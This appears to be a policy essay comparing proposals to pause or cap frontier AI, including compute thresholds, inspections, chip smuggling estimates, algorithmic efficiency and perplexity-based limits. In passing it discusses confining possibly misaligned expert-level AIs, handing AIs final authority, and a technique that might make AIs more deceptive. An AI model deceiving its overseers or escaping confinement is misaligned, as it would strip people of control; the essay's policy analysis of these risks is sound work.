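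From the early 2030s there would be a ceiling on what AIs can do. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models below it. Both governments would raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate, then stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Alexander thinks people could confine such AIs to secure data centres even if they were misaligned, but couldn't confine a superintelligence this way. Billions of these expert-level AIs would then work on alignment.

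AI 2040 proposes a general prohibition above a moving limit, with no exclusive developer. MacAskill wanted a monopoly because a developer without rivals can pause without falling behind. In AI 2040 the rivals pause together, so nobody needs a long lead. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a monopoly on AI would be terrible, because a few chief executives or one president would command an army of geniuses. He and his colleagues want dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier.

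However, the dates are part of the scenario, and the deal doesn't expire on any of them. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely. A government that signed in 2029 could plan around 2040 as the target date for ending the slowdown, but couldn't hold anyone to it.

The scenario also changes who judges whether the condition has been met. At first, the governments decide. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while politicians continue to run everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is mainly for the sake of the story. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, he would give them that long.

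Many people would object to this ending. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls AI companies' idea of letting AIs take charge deeply unwanted. But the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligence. If he is right, a ceiling like the one in AI 2040 can either end in a handover or stay where it is.

### What the Consortium decides

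Kokotajlo and his colleagues call the countries in the deal the Consortium. It has no laboratory and leaves each country to regulate its own companies. But it pauses AI at the expert level, extends inspections to the robot workforce, and wants the AIs it releases to the public to be bad at AI research. It also tries to get most progress from bigger computers instead of better algorithms, because algorithms, unlike data centres, can leak to a hidden project.

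AI 2040 is vague about how the countries reach these decisions. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, highlights an episode set in 2031, when a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, a method that lets an AI keep learning after its release. The method could be worth a lot of money, but regulators can't test a model for abilities it doesn't have yet. Chinese regulators think it's fine, while American regulators want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. In general, countries ban a practice everywhere once a majority, "weighted by bargaining clout", agrees that it is unsafe.

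The critic calls this half of a deal because each government can see what the other is doing and punish it severely, but there is no procedure for settling a dispute before it leads to punishment. Countries normally sign agreements to reduce what they have to fight over. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a disputes system so that power alone doesn't decide every case. The critic also doubts that the gap is an accident, since any procedure that suited Washington would tend to put off Beijing, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

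The punishment is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily reach them, and each side might also hold kill switches for the other's computers. Kokotajlo wants this because computing power would keep growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, companies would race with 10 or even 100 times the computing power they had when they stopped. Destroying the new data centres would put the race back roughly where it was. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes one reader who can't see Canadian voters agreeing to their part.

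The critic expects governments to hesitate too, because the arrangement would let a rival cripple their economy. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but here the warning would have to come from AI experts, who are known for disagreeing. A government might also destroy its rival's computers for reasons unrelated to AI, perhaps because its own economy depended less on computers.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure if someone proposed it. Until then, the author argued, countries that could see each other's research and destroy each other's data centres would be better off than they are now, even if they had to improvise a response to each dispute. That is a reasonable answer to whether the deal is better than none, but it is less helpful for judging how long the deal would last. That depends on how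 countries handle disputes like the one over continual learning. If the ceiling rises only when both governments agree, either can block an increase, and a government that loses patience can wreck the whole arrangement. A default rule would help, such as keeping a disputed method banned for six months while regulators from both countries test it.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, expects the deal to run into trouble before anyone signs it. China would like the deal because it would give China access to American algorithms and give Chinese companies time to catch up, but these are the terms the United States is least likely to accept. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

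### The case against a long delay

Alexander's most pressing reason for finishing within a decade or two is that treaties break down. He cites the START agreements, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the last expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years.

START is a more encouraging precedent than he suggests. It held for about thirty years, and a deal signed in 2029 that lasted as long would run until the late 2050s, long enough for AI 2040 and for some much slower plans. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted even longer, since 1970, but it mostly requires countries to forgo weapons they never had. An AI deal would have to restrain the two leading countries, as START did.

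Alexander's next reason is that some chips will stay hidden. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, since most are in enormous data centres and sales records would help them find many of the rest. He assumes that a government would cheat as much as it could and use the hidden 1.5% to train a dangerous military AI. The team calculates that this project would need somewhat more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

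Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) independently estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power at the time. Manufacturers' sales records don't reliably show where those chips went.

They would matter less by 2029, when the world in AI 2040 has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s. If China still had 15% of the total, as it did in 2025, it would have 30 million, and 660,000 would be about 2% of that. This is close to the team's 1.5%, although it excludes chips smuggled after 2025. But many of the older chips would have worn out by then, and China might declare some of the others. So 1.5% is plausible, but inspectors would need more than sales records to reach it.

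Alexander also worries, as MIRI's researchers do, that training will get cheaper. Once a university department's hardware was enough for training, countries that don't trust each other could no longer have a deal, because anyone might be hiding a few supercomputers. Some cheap measures would slow this trend, but he thinks stopping it could require authoritarian controls or a general economic slowdown.

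Other dangers accumulate during a delay. Alexander lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and worsening politics among the problems a safe AI might solve. At some point the risk of waiting would exceed the risk from AI, though he thinks this argument alone would allow a delay of decades.

Alignment may take longer to solve than a deal can last. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could solve alignment in a few years. Even if governments adopt the plan, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

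### Plan S and the case for more than 25 years

AI 2040 sketches four other courses the United States might take, including Plan S, which would shut down frontier AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) uses the name Plan S for MIRI's international agreement, whose drafters expect a halt of "potentially decades".

Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the best version of Plan S would stop AI from becoming more capable, give the world several years to think, and then let development resume. People often say that Plan S aims at more than 25 years, a figure from the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, where one participant used it to describe what another wanted. MIRI's agreement has unlimited duration and doesn't include that figure.

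AI 2040 treats Plan S as a serious proposal that might be better than its own. Its main concern is that Plan S would collapse within a decade or so and start another race. The choice between the two plans depends partly on how stable a deal would be and on whether more capable AIs would help with safety research early on. Someone who expects a stable deal and little help from the AIs should prefer Plan S.

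Mowshowitz quotes the view of Nate Soares of MIRI that people and AIs working together on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers, and that the honest answer is likely to be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he doesn't consider an attempt at it completely fatal, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

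The most detailed reply in the LessWrong discussion came from a reader who wanted to make a collapse less dangerous. The reader proposed that, as part of the pause, governments destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them, and the machines those factories use. Governments would also disperse the engineering teams so that their practical knowledge was lost. Unlike a ban on training alone, this would create a long delay if the deal failed. Rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, and governments could revive the deal in that time.

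One AI 2040 author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about covert projects. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips gives little advantage when everyone else has millions, but much more when nobody else has any. He imagined negotiations over how to restart AI dragging on in 2040 while a secret project, after a decade of improvements in algorithms, was only a few years from automating AI research.

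The reader was less afraid of a covert project. Spies would probably discover it, and governments that had blown up their own factories would surely bomb it. Its chips would also wear out after about five years of use, with no new ones to replace them. Even if it built a very capable AI, there would be no large data centres or robot armies for that AI to take over, whereas Plan A would create both. These are good reasons not to fear a small covert project, but they are weaker if one of the great powers has secretly kept a factory.

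Another participant preferred a version of Plan A that restricts the supply of computing power and lets algorithms keep improving, though more slowly. He thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

People who want limits to last even longer need to explain how they would use the time. Some would wait for technology to make people more intelligent. One AI 2040 author estimated that a large increase across the whole population would take at least 40 years even if everything moved extremely quickly, and thought it very unlikely even within 60. A researcher working on the technology expected embryo editing to succeed within a couple of decades, but the children would then have to grow up. A plan that depends on a more intelligent population would therefore need far more than 25 years.

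By October 2026 Alexander himself was putting Plan A and Plan S in a single category. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), which argues against asking AI companies to stop on their own, describes that category as a global pause that would "hopefully" last decades. During the pause, people could either prepare for superintelligence or strengthen the pause so that it could last indefinitely.

### What sixfold a year would do

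How soon developers could get around a limit by training with less compute depends on how fast algorithms improve. In December 2025 Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that rate at about sixfold a year. If a model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train now and that rate continues, a developer could match it five years from now with 10²⁷ ÷ 6⁵, or about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored, could complete that training in about three months.

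Over twenty years, the same calculation gives an absurd answer. 6²⁰ is about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, so the training run would need only 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which an H100 could finish in less than a thousandth of a second. By the usual rule of thumb, that is enough compute to train a 200,000-parameter model on one long novel. A model that small can't hold the information in a frontier model, however good the algorithm is.

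So the rate has to fall at some point, and nobody knows when. Researchers measured it over only a few years, while companies were increasing their spending on AI. Many improvements may also depend on large amounts of computing power. One participant in the LessWrong discussion put the share at about 90%. If that is right, a method that saves a lot of computation in a huge data centre may save much less on sixteen chips. Sudden leaps that work with far less computation than the frontier uses seem to be rare, as a commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* points out.

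Restricting research would lower the rate further, since researchers would run fewer experiments and learn less from one another's papers, which are one of the main ways new methods spread. The same discussion included a proposal to restrict what AI researchers may publish, as the United States has done for military radar since the Second World War. But the proposal would also place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories to enforce the rules, so both governments would learn of any extremely efficient method and could secretly use it.

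AI 2040 relies on publication instead, on the theory that companies will invest less in algorithms they can't keep to themselves. Romeo Dean, a co-author, has since accepted that the proposal will have to rely mostly on regulation.

The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry doubted that regulators could control AI progress. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about training data that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Some academics notice that the model also seems smarter and write to the American regulator, which has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time the regulator raises this with India, European and American companies have copied the technique. A month later, tests suggest that the technique may make AIs more deceptive, but by then the president would have to threaten other leaders to get it withdrawn. The reader guessed that this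 kind of regulation could slow progress by half at most.

At half speed, a year's progress takes two years, so the yearly gain falls from sixfold to the square root of 6, or about 2.4-fold. The table gives the FLOP needed to match a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. It includes the threefold rate that MIRI's researchers cite and a much slower rate for comparison.

| Yearly gain | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
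|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 times | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2.4 times (half speed) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1.5 times | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²³ |

The smallest numbers are impossible for the reasons above, but the slower rates are informative. Halving the speed of research doubles the time a threshold stays useful, from five years to ten in this example. Even at 1.5 times a year, which would require very tight restrictions, sixteen H100s could match today's 10²⁷ model after twenty years by running for about seven months. Alexander's worry about training with little compute therefore applies even at rates well below sixfold. It counts against any long halt that restricts only large training runs, but much less against one that also restricts research and chips.

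Chips matter because they get cheaper too. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Alexander's blog, puts the fall in price per FLOP at 30% a year. At that rate, the same computation would cost about 1,250 times less after twenty years, even without better algorithms. A threshold set in FLOP would still cover the same models, but many more people could afford to cross it in secret unless the chip factories were dismantled.

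### Models already below the limits

Some training compute thresholds are too high to cover even today's models. In his December 2026 reply to Pachocki, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and that most of the recent growth in capability had come from better algorithms.

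Aguirre's cap and MacAskill's threshold are both 10²⁷ FLOP, so neither would cover these models. Under MacAskill's treaty, a company could have trained some of the best AIs of 2026 outside the international project without asking permission, leaving a large gap in the project's monopoly from the start. The project could lower the threshold, but only if it knew how much computation companies were really using, and outsiders' estimates had been too high. Aguirre's plan relies less on the compute figure, because his liability and licensing rules also depend on what a system can do.

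MAGIC and MIRI set their limits at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would almost certainly cover the same models. Kaplan gave only an upper bound, but OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with well over 10²⁴ FLOP. ControlAI's licensing threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP might cover only some of these models.

Governments may still have reason to count chips. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and companies use it for far more than the final training run. A treaty that controlled a company's total computing power could slow the company down even if none of its models crossed a threshold.

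### Limits that rise with safeguards

In 2026, employees of frontier AI companies began to ask for ways to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 of them, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for doing so. It doesn't propose a specific limit or duration.

The AI Futures Project responded with quicker and smaller measures than its Plan A. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested that it may be better to start with American regulation and extend it abroad later, the reverse of the order in AI 2040. This would also slow China somewhat, since Chinese companies would have less advanced American models to learn from or steal. In November Larsen and Dean proposed that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the disclosures, and limit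 the share used to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to put Plan A or Plan S in place.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on the limits and revise them over time, and nobody would pass one without first showing adequate safeguards. The proposal gives no company an exclusive right. A limit would stay in place indefinitely if nobody showed adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman accept this because they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

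Somebody would have to measure how close a model was to the limit. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, Pachocki's measure, which expresses pretraining loss. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity has a clear advantage over counting FLOP because nobody has to lower the limit when algorithms improve. If a new algorithm reaches the same perplexity with a sixth of the computation, the company reaches the same limit sooner.

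Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he objected that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning and thought companies could easily game it. The measure would also give them a reason to shift more of their effort into reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without counting towards the limit.

A company that had reached the agreed perplexity could therefore spend the next year improving its model at programming or AI research without breaking the rules. Tests of what the model can do would catch this, but only after the company had trained it.
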